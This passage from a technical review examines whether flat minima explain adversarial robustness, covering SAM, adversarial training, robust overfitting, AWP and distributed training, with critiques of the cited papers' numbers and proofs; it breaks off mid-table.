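The network classifies jets, the sprays of particles that detectors record after a collision. One class comes from Higgs bosons decaying into a bottom quark and its antiquark, and the other from ordinary quarks and gluons. The network receives 602 numbers per jet: the jet's mass and momentum, and 15 quantities for each of 40 constituent particles. It has three hidden layers, one output and 88,001 parameters, and is trained on 500,000 simulated jets of each class.

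Rothen and colleagues compared ordinary training with FGSM, five-step PGD, SAM and a sparse form of SAM that perturbs only some of the weights. They tuned the radii on the training simulator alone and chose 0.007 for both input attacks. They then estimated the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in input space and in weight space, separately for the two classes. The table gives averages over random seeds for networks trained and tested on the simulator Pythia.

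| Training | Input, Higgs jets | Input, background jets | Weights, Higgs jets | Weights, background jets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| SAM | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Sparse SAM | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| FGSM | 0.17 | 0.024 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| PGD | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

For Higgs jets, PGD training cut the input eigenvalue by a factor of 15 and more than doubled the weight eigenvalue. SAM cut the weight eigenvalue to about a third and left the input eigenvalue almost unchanged. Adding a second simulator, Herwig, gives four combinations of training and test data. Both input attacks raised the weight eigenvalue for both classes in all four combinations. Rothen and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on the loss in each space and found the same pattern. They conclude that sharpness in one space is visibly uncorrelated with sharpness in the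 other.

The eigenvalues come from partial Hessians. The one for the weights covers only the last layer, which has 33 of the 88,001 parameters, and the one for the inputs covers only the first five of the 40 constituents. Rothen and colleagues argue that these parts matter most, but the other layers could behave differently. The SAM radius is also hard to interpret. As printed, the formula moves every weight by 0.7, a Euclidean distance of about 208. A network could hardly learn with steps that large, so the code probably rescales the gradient in the usual way.

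### Confidence and feature size

Lower confidence might explain why PGD training raised the weight eigenvalue, but this is an inference, because Rothen and colleagues do not report the networks' confidence. For a single output, as for softmax, the last layer's curvature scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability, and with the squared size of the hidden features. If the typical probability for a Higgs jet fell from 0.95 to 0.88, $p(1-p)$ would rise from 0.048 to 0.106. If the features were unchanged, this would account for nearly all of the eigenvalue's rise from 0.31 to 0.72. Walter and colleagues likewise attributed the slightly sharper last layer of their adversarially trained ResNet to lower confidence.

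Lower confidence cannot explain the drop in the input column, though. If we ignore the curvature of the score itself, the input Hessian is $p(1-p)$ times the outer product of the score's input gradient with itself, so lower confidence raises input curvature too. But the input eigenvalue fell fifteenfold, so PGD training must have made the score much less steep. In the example, $p(1-p)$ rises by a factor of 2.2, so the slope would have to fall by a factor of almost six.

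The same reasoning suggests that SAM did not flatten the last layer just by making the network more confident. Greater confidence would also have lowered the input eigenvalue, unless the score became steeper. Smaller hidden features, offset by larger last-layer weights, fit the numbers better. Some of SAM's apparent flatness may therefore come from rescaling, which a measure that includes the size of the weights would have ruled out.

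### Transfer between simulators

Physicists train such classifiers on simulated jets but use them on real ones, so the network should not learn the quirks of one simulator. The simulators Pythia and Herwig approximate jet formation differently. Herwig's jets contain more particles, and its background jets tend to have higher masses. Rothen and colleagues trained on one simulator, tested on the other and measured the AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random Higgs jet above a random background jet. After ordinary training on Pythia, the AUC on Herwig was 0.953, compared with 0.974 for a network trained on Herwig. After training on Herwig, the AUC on Pythia was 0.965, compared with 0.978 for a network trained on Pythia.

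They report each method's gain as the share of this gap that it closes:

$$\Delta=\frac{S_{\text{method}}-S_{\text{ordinary}}}{S_{\text{target}}-S_{\text{ordinary}}}.$$

Here $S_{\text{target}}$ is the score of an ordinary network trained on the test simulator. The next table shows these shares alongside the Higgs-jet eigenvalues on the test simulator.

| Training | Pythia to Herwig: input eigenvalue | Weight eigenvalue | Gap closed | Herwig to Pythia: input eigenvalue | Weight eigenvalue | Gap closed |
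|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0 | 1.23 | 1.30 | 0 |
| SAM | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Sparse SAM | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| FGSM | 0.16 | 1.01 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 2.15 | 0.44 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 1.91 | 0.76 |

All four methods improved transfer, and Rothen and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that flatter minima generalise better. The table supports the hypothesis only if "flatter" can mean flatter in either input space or weight space. From Herwig to Pythia, PGD closed the largest share of the gap although its weight eigenvalue was higher than that of ordinary training, while SAM had by far the lowest weight eigenvalue and closed the smallest share. In this direction, lower input eigenvalues went with better transfer across all five methods, although the uncertainties overlap. This pattern did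 not hold from Pythia to Herwig, where sparse SAM had the highest input eigenvalue and the best transfer. Flat weights are therefore not necessary for good transfer, and neither eigenvalue predicts transfer in both directions.

The AUC shares are also less certain than the paper's stated uncertainty of 0.01 to 0.03 suggests, because the scores varied by 0.001 to 0.004 between seeds and the gaps are just 0.021 and 0.013. A steadier score is the number of background jets for each one that the network wrongly accepts when it keeps 85% of the Higgs jets. From Herwig to Pythia, PGD raised this number from 15.0 to 20.7, against a target of 24.2, while SAM raised it to 15.6. In the other direction, SAM and PGD both raised it from 11.3 to 13.8, while FGSM barely raised it.

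Part of PGD's advantage may come from reliance on jet mass and have little to do with minima. Input attacks made the network's decisions depend more on jet mass, which helps more when the test jets come from Pythia, because the masses of Higgs and background jets differ more there than in Herwig. Rothen and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the difference between the two directions. Their PGD network even did slightly better than the ordinary one on the simulator it was trained on, which they take as a sign that the ordinary network overfits. They have not yet tested any of the methods on real collisions.

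### Sharper weights at larger attack radii

Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019) had already studied image networks in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*. They plotted the loss along directions in weight space and found, to their surprise, that adversarial training did not make it flatter. They used filter normalisation, which scales the perturbation of each filter, a small group of weights, to the size of that filter. Simple rescaling of the weights therefore cannot explain their result.

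Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, studied how sharpness depends on the attack radius. For a linear classifier and a Euclidean attack, the robust loss on one example is

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(y\,w\cdot x-\epsilon\|w\|)}\big).$$

Its Hessian in the weights contains the term

$$\frac{\epsilon(1-p)}{\|w\|}\left(I-\frac{ww^{\top}}{\|w\|^2}\right),$$

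where $p$ is now the probability of the correct class after the attack. The term exists because the worst perturbation points against $w$ and turns whenever $w$ turns. It grows with $\epsilon$ directly, and also because a stronger attack lowers $p$.

Yamada and colleagues prove that sharpness increases with the radius, but their proof assumes that the gradient is zero at every attacked example. In this model, that means $y\,x=\epsilon\,w/\|w\|$, so every example must be the same point, up to sign, at a distance of exactly $\epsilon$ from the origin. The theorem compares networks trained at different radii, but no dataset can satisfy this assumption at more than one radius.

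The Hessian term doesn't need the assumption. For the classifier with $w=(3,4)$ and $x=(0.6,0.8)$, the largest curvature of the robust loss is 0.007 at radius 0, 0.018 at radius 0.5 and 0.043 at radius 0.8. The weights are the same in all three cases, so a larger radius can make the robust loss sharper without changing the weights. Yamada and colleagues also found that trained ResNet-18s had sharper robust losses and larger gaps between training and test performance at larger radii. Their experiments do not separate the radius's effect on the loss from its effect on the trained weights.

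*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) includes an analysis with fixed weights, which, according to Yamada and colleagues, compares the loss at original and perturbed inputs in a single model. For logistic regression, the paper shows that moving an input in the direction that raises the loss also makes the gradient larger, and so makes the loss sharper in weight space. In the example above, the factor $1-p$ that scales the gradient is 0.007 at radius 0, 0.076 at radius 0.5 and 0.27 at radius 0.8.

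These results are compatible with the finding that flatter adversarially trained networks tend to be more robust. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* compares adversarially trained networks with one another, while Prabhu and colleagues compare them with ordinary networks.

### Robustness from SAM alone

Zhang and colleagues asked the reverse question, whether perturbing only the weights makes a network more stable under input attacks. They trained a version of ResNet-18 on unaltered CIFAR-100 images and tested it with AutoAttack at a Euclidean radius of 32/255. They compared SAM with the standard optimisers SGD and Adam. For adversarial training, the table gives the maximum-norm radius used in training.

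| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.5$ | 77.8% | 30.1% |
| Adversarial training, 1/255 | 72.1% | 58.6% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 58.3% | 52.4% |

SAM with $\rho=0.4$ more than doubled the robust accuracy of SGD and also improved clean accuracy. The paper's opening comparison, from 3.4% to 25.4%, shows a larger gain because its baseline is Adam rather than SGD. Adversarial training at a radius of only 1/255 more than doubled the robust accuracy of this SAM network, but its clean accuracy was 4.4 points lower than SGD's. On CIFAR-10, SGD reached 31.7% under the same attack, SAM with $\rho=0.4$ reached 51.8%, and adversarial training at 8/255 reached 79.5%.

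Gains on other tasks were mostly smaller. On VOC2012, where the network labels every pixel in an image, the score under a PGD attack of radius 1/255 rose from 37.7 with SGD to at most 40.4 with SAM. Adversarial training at the same radius reached 50.2 but lowered the score on unaltered images from 66.9 to 50.8. In a language model that classifies film reviews, SAM reduced the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 22.7% to 17.1%.

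A Euclidean radius of 32/255 (about 0.13) is very small for an image attack, since shifting every colour value by just 1/255 moves a picture by 0.22. Three of the same researchers, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), used a harder test in a workshop paper, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*. They measured accuracy under ten-step PGD at maximum-norm radii of 1/255 and 2/255.

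| Training | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-100, 1/255 | CIFAR-100, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.6% | 8.9% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 56.1% | 15.6% | 28.3% | 6.5% |
| Adversarial training, 1/255 | 86.4% | 75.5% | 60.4% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 81.5% | 78.4% | 55.1% | 50.4% |

Doubling the radius removed most of SAM's robustness but little of the robustness from adversarial training. Neither paper tests SAM alone at the standard radius of 8/255, but an attacker at that radius can use every perturbation that succeeded at 2/255, so the SAM networks' worst-case accuracy at 8/255 is at most 15.6% on CIFAR-10 and 6.5% on CIFAR-100. Adversarially trained ResNet-18s keep between 44% and 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

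Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy matters more. Their evidence supports this only for very weak attacks. One might expect a benefit only at small perturbation radii, because Ma and Ying's inequality connects flat weights to gentle slopes at the training inputs but does not limit how the network behaves further away.

### The robust-feature model

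To explain SAM's effect, Zhang and colleagues use the linear model described earlier, in which a classifier can rely on one robust variable or many fragile ones. The robust variable equals the label $y=\pm1$ with probability $p$. Each of $n$ fragile variables is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. A linear classifier gives each fragile variable a weight of 1 and the robust variable a weight of $w_1$. Its accuracy is

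$$u(w_1)=p\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta n+w_1}{\sqrt n}\right)+(1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta n-w_1}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight for unaltered data:

$$w_1^{*}=\frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2\eta}.$$

An attack of radius $\epsilon<\eta$ lowers the useful mean of every fragile variable from $\eta$ to $\eta-\epsilon$, so adversarial training gives the same formula with $\eta-\epsilon$ in the denominator. With $n=100$, $p=0.95$, $\eta=0.2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the weight on the robust variable rises from 7.4 to 14.7. Accuracy on unaltered data falls from 99.2% to 98.5%, while accuracy under attack rises from 94.1% to 96.0%. The model reproduces the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. A similar shift may explain why input attacks made the Higgs classifier rely more on jet mass, although Rothen and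 colleagues did not test this.

In the model, SAM moves $w_1$ by up to $\rho$ in either direction and maximises the lower of the two resulting accuracies. These accuracies are equal at the best $w_1$. Accuracy falls more slowly above $w_1^{*}$ than below it, so SAM's solution is slightly above $w_1^{*}$ and also gives the robust variable more weight. Zhang and colleagues calculate that SAM multiplies the weight by about $1+\tfrac23\rho^2$.

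This coefficient is too large. The proof replaces the factor $e^{-w^2/2n}$, which comes from the normal density, with $e^{-w^2}$. To correct it, expand the accuracy around its maximum as $u(w_1^{*}+t)\approx u(w_1^{*})+\tfrac12at^2+\tfrac16bt^3$. The accuracies at a distance $\rho$ on either side of $w_1^{*}+s$ are equal when $s\approx-b\rho^2/6a$. With the proper density, $b/a=-2w_1^{*}/n$, so

$$w_1^{\text{SAM}}\approx w_1^{*}\left(1+\frac{\rho^2}{3n}\right).$$

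With 100 fragile variables and a radius of 0.01, SAM gives an increase of 0.00003%, not the 0.007% that the published formula gives. Adversarial training at the same radius gives 5.3%. To match that, SAM would need a radius of about 4, not the 0.28 that the published formula implies, if the approximation still held at that size.

The correction doesn't change the direction of the effect, but the model no longer supports expecting gains as large as those in the experiments. The model also perturbs only $w_1$ and fixes the other weights at 1. Without that restriction, SAM could make its perturbation harmless by enlarging all the weights together, because a linear classifier's accuracy does not depend on their overall scale.

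### Data augmentation

Augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its pictures without searching for the worst alteration. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that it flattens the weights, because a low loss around each input implies a low loss around the weights, and vice versa. Their proof replaces the network with its linear approximation, in which an input change $\delta$ and a weight change $v$ have the same effect if

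$$J_x\,\delta=J_w\,v .$$

$J_x$ and $J_w$ are the matrices of the outputs' first derivatives with respect to the input and the weights. Their singular values, $\sigma$, are the factors by which they stretch vectors along different directions. A weight change $v$ has a matching input change no longer than $\|v\|\,\sigma^w_{\max}/\sigma^x_{\min}$. If the loss is low within an input radius $r$ of every example, it is also low within a weight radius of $r\,\sigma^x_{\min}/\sigma^w_{\max}$. This holds even though all the examples share one weight change, because each example can have its own matching input change.

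On CIFAR-100, however, Yoo and Yoon measured a smallest input singular value of 0.20 and a largest weight singular value of 52.56, so an input radius of 0.5 guarantees a weight radius of only 0.0019. That is about 1/26 of a SAM radius of 0.05. Conversely, guaranteeing an input radius of 0.5 from weight flatness would take a weight radius of about 1.5, at which the linear approximation is doubtful. This reverse argument also requires the average loss to be exactly zero throughout the weight ball, because if the average is only small, a single example among $n$ can have a loss up to $n$ times the average.

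In a second theorem, Yoo and Yoon compare the sharpest zero-loss network possible under ordinary training with the sharpest possible under augmentation. They show that the sharpest network under ordinary training has a flat radius of zero, so the one under augmentation cannot be sharper. The theorem does not determine which solutions training finds.

The experiments used wide residual networks trained with five augmentation methods. AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix produce some images close to the originals, while DeepAugment and StyleAugment produce almost none on CIFAR. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. Lower values mean flatter weights or fewer errors. The noise measure is the inverse of the largest random weight noise that the loss tolerates. The last row comes from a separate test of FGSM training at 8/255.

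| Training | Noise measure | Average loss under weight noise | Worst-case sharpness | Error, Euclidean radius 0.5 | Error, maximum-norm radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 166.7 | 1.01 | 10.28 | 77.67% | 98.48% |
| AugMix | 116.7 | 0.52 | 7.42 | 70.68% | 99.57% |
| RandAugment | 113.7 | 0.46 | 7.32 | 76.30% | 99.86% |
| PixMix | 105.3 | 0.37 | 9.19 | 65.24% | 99.46% |
| DeepAugment | 66.9 | 0.71 | 11.13 | 91.07% | 100.00% |
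| StyleAugment | 122.8 | 1.14 | 19.84 | 91.13% | 99.97% |
| FGSM | 158.2 | 1.25 | 16.36 | 69.24% | 94.55% |

AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix gave flatter weights than ordinary training by all three measures, and fewer errors under the Euclidean attack. Part of the reduction in errors reflects higher accuracy on unaltered images, about 96% compared with 90%. At 8/255, each method led to slightly more errors than ordinary training despite the flatter weights. DeepAugment gave the flattest weights by the noise measure but was among the least robust methods.

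AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix again gave flatter weights by every measure on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, but robustness fell. The error under a Euclidean attack of radius 0.25 rose from 57.89% to between 58.86% and 63.57%.

Flatness was more closely associated with resistance to blur, noise and other common corruptions. In Yoo and Yoon's tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AugMix cut the error from 30.5% to 15.2%, PixMix to 10.6% and FGSM training to 24.1%. Zhang and colleagues instead found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 34.9% to 15.7%. Their ordinary network was half as accurate on such images as Yoo and Yoon's, so the two tests probably differed in more than the training method.

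Yoo and Yoon suggest that adversarial training finds minima flat enough to absorb small perturbations. In their measurements, however, FGSM training led to sharper minima than ordinary training by two of three measures on CIFAR-10 and by all three on CIFAR-100. But these networks are poor examples of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a seven-step PGD attack at the training radius still produced a 94.55% error rate, so the network had probably undergone catastrophic overfitting. The average loss under weight noise also includes the loss before any noise is added, so a network that fits clean images less well can look sharper by that measure.

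Combining FGSM training with AugMix made the CIFAR-10 network flatter by all three measures. Its error under the Euclidean attack fell from 69.24% to 62.86%, but its error at 8/255 rose from 94.55% to 98.40%.

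## Flatness of the robust loss and robust overfitting

As adversarial training continues, a network can become more stable around its training images but less stable around new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. It is a useful test case because researchers can track both stability to input attacks and flatness in weight space during a single training run.

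### Less robust after more training

Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the robust test error, the share of test pictures misclassified under attack, reached its low of 43.2%. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, although the robust loss on the training pictures kept falling. Other datasets gave the same pattern under maximum-norm attacks:

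| Dataset | Radius | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

In robust overfitting, the training attack still works and the robustness on training pictures is real, whereas in the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training, the network learns to defeat a weak attack. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, a ResNet-18 classified 84% of attacked training pictures correctly after 200 epochs but only 43% of attacked test pictures. After ordinary training, the corresponding gap on unaltered pictures is below ten points.

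The training objective allows a gap between robustness on training pictures and on new ones because it limits the loss only inside 50,000 small balls, one around each training picture. A photograph of a different cat lies outside all of them. The network can lower the objective by learning features that most cats share, which also helps with new cats. It can also bend its decision boundary around individual training pictures until each ball is on the correct side, but this may leave the boundary very close to a new picture. Late in training, when the network already handles typical pictures, more of the remaining improvement probably comes from bending the boundary.

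The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training pictures, used them to choose when to stop, and got a robust test error of 46.9% with a ResNet-18, close to the run's lowest error of 46.7%. None of the standard regularisers did as well when training ran to the end. Weight decay finished at 55.2%, cutout (which masks part of each picture) at 48.8% and mixup (which blends pairs of pictures) at 49.1%. Larger networks had lower robust error but still overfitted.

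Early stopping also changed the ranking of published methods. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its attacked copy, had a reported robust error of 43.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point, reached 42.3% with the same architecture and attack. Much of the apparent progress since PGD training came from comparing an early checkpoint of the new method with a late checkpoint of the old one.

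### Moving the weights and attacking again

A sideways shift between training loss and test loss does less harm where the loss surface is flat. This geometric argument for flat minima also applies to the robust loss $R(w)$, the average worst-case loss that adversarial training minimises. The flatness of $R$ depends on the rise $R(w+v)-R(w)$ when the weights move by $v$. Computing $R(w+v)$ requires a new attack on every picture, because the worst perturbation for the old weights is generally not the worst for the new ones.

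The linear classifier with weights $w=(3,4)$ and input $x=(0.6,0.8)$ shows how much this matters. The attack radius is 0.8, and the weights move by $v=(-2,1.5)$, which is perpendicular to $w$ and half as long.

| Loss | At $w$ | At $w+v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Under the attack computed for $w$ | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Under an attack recomputed for $w+v$ | 0.313 | 0.464 |

The clean loss and the loss on the old adversarial example are both perfectly flat in this direction, but the robust loss is not, because the attack changes direction as the weights change. This change also produces the extra curvature that Yamada and colleagues analysed in logistic regression. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* argues that earlier plots, including those of Prabhu and colleagues, missed the link between flatness and robust generalisation because they reused attacks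 computed for the original weights. Recomputing the attack for the new weights can make the measured rise in loss larger but not smaller.

The paper uses recomputed attacks to measure the flatness of the robust loss surface during a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10. The surface stayed flat up to the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 103, then grew sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. The same happened with other architectures, datasets and learning-rate schedules.

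### Attacking the inputs, then the weights

The paper's method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), tries to keep the surface flat throughout training. Each step begins with a ten-step PGD attack on the batch, as in ordinary adversarial training. Holding the attacked pictures fixed, AWP then computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights and moves each layer $l$ uphill by

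$$v_l=\gamma\,\|w_l\|\,\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|},$$

where $g_l$ is that layer's gradient. With $\gamma=0.005$, a layer whose weights have a norm of 20 moves by 0.1. AWP computes a second gradient at the moved weights, takes the descent step and subtracts $v$, so that only the descent step remains. This is essentially SAM on attacked pictures, with a separate radius for each layer. It adds about 8% to the training time, and taking more ascent steps on the weights made almost no difference.

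The next table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy under twenty-step PGD with a radius of 8/255, at the best checkpoint and at the last one.

| Dataset | Plain training, best | Plain training, last | AWP, best | AWP, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.36% | 44.49% | 59.12% | 55.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79% | 44.44% | 55.39% | 54.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22% | 20.82% | 30.71% | 30.28% |

On CIFAR-10, AWP reduced the drop in robust accuracy after the best checkpoint from 8.4 points to 0.7 and raised the peak by 2.6 points. With a larger network evaluated under AutoAttack, the peak rose from 52.60% to 54.04% for plain adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% for TRADES. Clean accuracy fell slightly or not at all.

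Attacking the inputs does not by itself keep the robust loss flat in weight space, so AWP's second attack can still have an effect. Moving the weights of a finished adversarially trained network uphill by 0.5% of each layer's norm raised its robust loss markedly, while random moves had to be about as large as the weights themselves to have an obvious effect. After epoch 103, the network also became more stable to attacks on its training pictures, yet its robust loss became sharper in the weights. Input attacks are not necessarily the cause of this sharpening, though, since the same attacks were used during the first 100 epochs, when the loss was flat.

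The AWP paper also explains why the flattest network need not be the most robust. Test robustness is training robustness minus the gap between the two, and flatness seems to affect mainly the gap. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.02 gave the flattest surface and the smallest gap, but the network fitted the training images so poorly that its test robustness fell. Random weight perturbations as large as the weights gave about the same flatness as AWP at $\gamma=0.005$ but lower robustness. This last result is awkward for the paper's theoretical justification, a bound that, like SAM's, concerns random weight perturbations.

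### A correlation of 0.85

The AWP paper assessed flatness from plots. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* measured it for a large set of CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all ResNet-18s, trained with different objectives, regularisers, activation functions and learning rates. The average-case measure is the mean rise in robust loss over ten random weight perturbations. The worst-case measure uses PGD to search for the weight and input perturbations together, within a far smaller weight radius. Simple rescaling of the layers affects neither measure.

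Across the networks, the average-case flatness measure of the robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with the robust test loss, and the worst-case measure had a correlation of 0.54. The average-case measure of the clean loss had a correlation of only 0.27 with the robust test loss. A claim that flat minima are robust therefore depends heavily on whether flatness is measured on the robust loss or the clean loss.

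The table shows some of the networks. Lower rises mean flatter surfaces, and the errors are under AutoAttack.

| Training | Robust test error | Robust training error | Average-case rise | Worst-case rise | Robust test error, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8% | 10.7% | 1.21 | 6.48 | 54.6% |
| AWP | 54.3% | 43.1% | 0.35 | 2.68 | 53.6% |
| Extra unlabelled pictures | 48.9% | 43.2% | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9% |
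| TRADES | 56.7% | 15.8% | 0.57 | 2.25 | 53.4% |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 46.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 | 56.9% |
| Label smoothing | 61.2% | 8.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 | 54.0% |
| Constant learning rate | 62.9% | 37.8% | 0.44 | 0.90 | 58.9% |
| SiLU activation | 60.0% | 5.6% | 1.71 | 4.20 | 53.7% |
| Weight averaging | 60.0% | 10.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 | 53.0% |
| Batches of 8 | 58.2% | 31.4% | 1.55 | 12.27 | 58.2% |

AWP fits the overall trend well. Its robust error is 8.5 points lower than that of plain training, and its average-case rise is less than a third as large. But most of that advantage comes from avoiding robust overfitting. With early stopping, the difference in error shrinks to one point, which may be chance with only 1,000 test images. Whenever early stopping improved robustness, it also found a flatter point along the same training run.

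### Robust loss is not robust error

The correlation of 0.85 is with the robust loss, which depends on confidence as well as on mistakes. At the end of plain training, the average robust test loss was 3.91, far above the 2.3 of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability. A network has to be confidently wrong on many attacked pictures to reach such a loss. It can lower that loss a lot by becoming less confident, without classifying more pictures correctly.

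Lower confidence can also make the robust loss look flatter, because scaling the perturbation radius with the size of the weights does not cancel the effect of multiplying all the scores. If a network misclassifies some attacked pictures, multiplying its scores by a large factor increases both its robust loss and the amount that loss rises when the weights are perturbed, almost in proportion to the factor. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect differences in confidence.

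Two rows of the table support this reading. With a constant learning rate, the robust error was the same as with plain training, but the average-case rise was about a third as large and the robust loss was half as large (1.92). Label smoothing, which trains the network to give less confident answers, nearly halved the rise but improved the error by only 1.6 points. The paper itself notes that when the robust loss is above about 2.3, reducing it has little effect on the error.

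### Exceptions and a possible common cause

Smooth activation functions such as SiLU, which replace ReLU's sharp corner with a curve, gave slightly lower robust error than ReLU but a larger average-case rise, so they look flatter only by the worst-case measure. Averaging the weights, a method meant to find the centre of a wide minimum, improved the error by 2.8 points without reducing the average-case rise. Training in batches of eight lowered the error by 4.6 points even though the surface was sharper by both measures. Varying the strength of weight clipping, which caps the size of every weight, reversed the usual relationship. Tightening the cap from 0.01 to 0.005 increased the rise from 0.26 to 0.41 but lowered the error from 59.6% to 56.5%.

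The paper also tested eight networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. As a group, these early-stopped networks were flatter and more robust than the paper's own, which the paper presents as confirmation that flatness and robustness are linked. Within the group, however, the flatter networks tended to be less robust. The network with the lowest robust error, 40.8%, has the largest average-case rise, 0.70, and the correlation between rise and robust loss across all eight is −0.84. Eight networks with different architectures and training data are too few to establish that this reversal holds generally, but they suggest that much of the original correlation comes from how far each network has overfitted.

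The paper proposes that strong regularisation finds flatter minima, which then generalise better. But regularisation could produce both flatness and robustness without one causing the other. The most robust third of the paper's methods fitted the training data much less closely, with an average robust training error of 36.3% against 9.9% in the least robust third. A network that never fits its decision boundary to individual training images could be flatter and more robust for that reason alone.

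AWP is the best evidence that flatness itself matters, because it directly targets the loss around the weights. But it also raised the robust training error from 10.7% to 43.1%, so some of its benefit may come from fitting the training data less closely. Still, AWP beat the best checkpoint of plain training, which weight decay, cutout and mixup failed to do in the same comparison, so it seems to add something that ordinary regularisers lack. A poor fit isn't necessary either, since TRADES got a fairly flat surface and a robust test error of 56.7% while misclassifying only 15.8% of attacked training pictures. Flatness probably contributes to robustness, but less than the correlation across methods suggests.

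### Noise in the weights

Later methods have mostly combined weight perturbations with existing forms of adversarial training. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2023) adds small Gaussian noise to the weights instead of a worst-case change. Large random perturbations had failed in the AWP experiments, but this method combines the noise with TRADES, which compares the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. It trains the network so that the two outputs also respond similarly to changes in the weights.

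If $g_x(w)$ is the output for picture $x$, a small weight change $u$ gives

$$g_x(w+u)\approx g_x(w)+g_x'(w)^{\top}u+\tfrac12\,u^{\top}g_x''(w)\,u .$$

Their loss compares each of the three terms for the clean image with the corresponding term for the attacked image. They use Jensen's inequality to justify splitting the loss this way, but convexity bounds the loss at an average of several points, not at their sum, so the split is better understood as a heuristic.

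On CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, the extra terms raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.0% to 54.2% for TRADES and from 56.2% to 57.4% for TRADES with AWP. Clean accuracy rose by about one point in both cases. The gain was as large with AWP as without it, which suggests that the two kinds of weight perturbation do different things. The method takes 42% more time per epoch than TRADES and twice the memory.

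Jin and colleagues also compare their ResNet-18 with an earlier network trained with weight averaging, which reached 52.14% accuracy under PGD and 49.44% under AutoAttack. For their own method, they report 55.13% and 50.8% in the text, but 54.91% and 50.3% for the same setting in a table. Either way, the advantage under AutoAttack is only about one point. They attribute the gains to flatter minima, but the landscapes in their main comparison show how the loss changes with the input, not the weights, and they report no numerical measure of flatness. The results therefore support training with noisy weights more strongly than they support flatness as the explanation.

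### Sharper but more robust

Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025), in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, ask whether flatter models are always more robust. They study training shared among several computers, or agents. In the centralised version, all agents update one common network with their averaged gradient. In the decentralised versions, each agent has its own network and part of the data, and repeatedly averages its weights with those of its neighbours. Under the "diffusion" rule, an agent takes its gradient step before averaging, while under "consensus" it averages first, then applies a gradient computed at its old weights.

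Because the agents hold different data, their gradients differ even at a minimum of the overall robust loss. These differences cancel in the centralised version, but in the decentralised versions they keep pushing the individual networks away from the minimum. Cao and colleagues prove that, near a minimum, this adds a term of order $\mu^2$ to the expected excess loss, where $\mu$ is the learning rate. Centralised training has only a noise term of order $\mu/B$, for batch size $B$, so the extra term matters when batches are large. A network that leaves minima more easily is less likely to settle in a sharp one, so decentralised training should end in flatter minima. The proof requires the attack radius to be very small, at most of order $\mu^2$.

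The experiments agreed with the theory for weaker attacks. At 3/255, the decentralised networks were both flatter and more robust than the centralised one. At 8/255, the diffusion network was noticeably sharper than the centralised network on CIFAR-10, and still more robust. These are the results for 16 agents with batches of 128 each:

| Training | Final clean accuracy | Best accuracy under AutoAttack | Final accuracy under AutoAttack |
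|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 71.44% | 35.89% | 35.86% |
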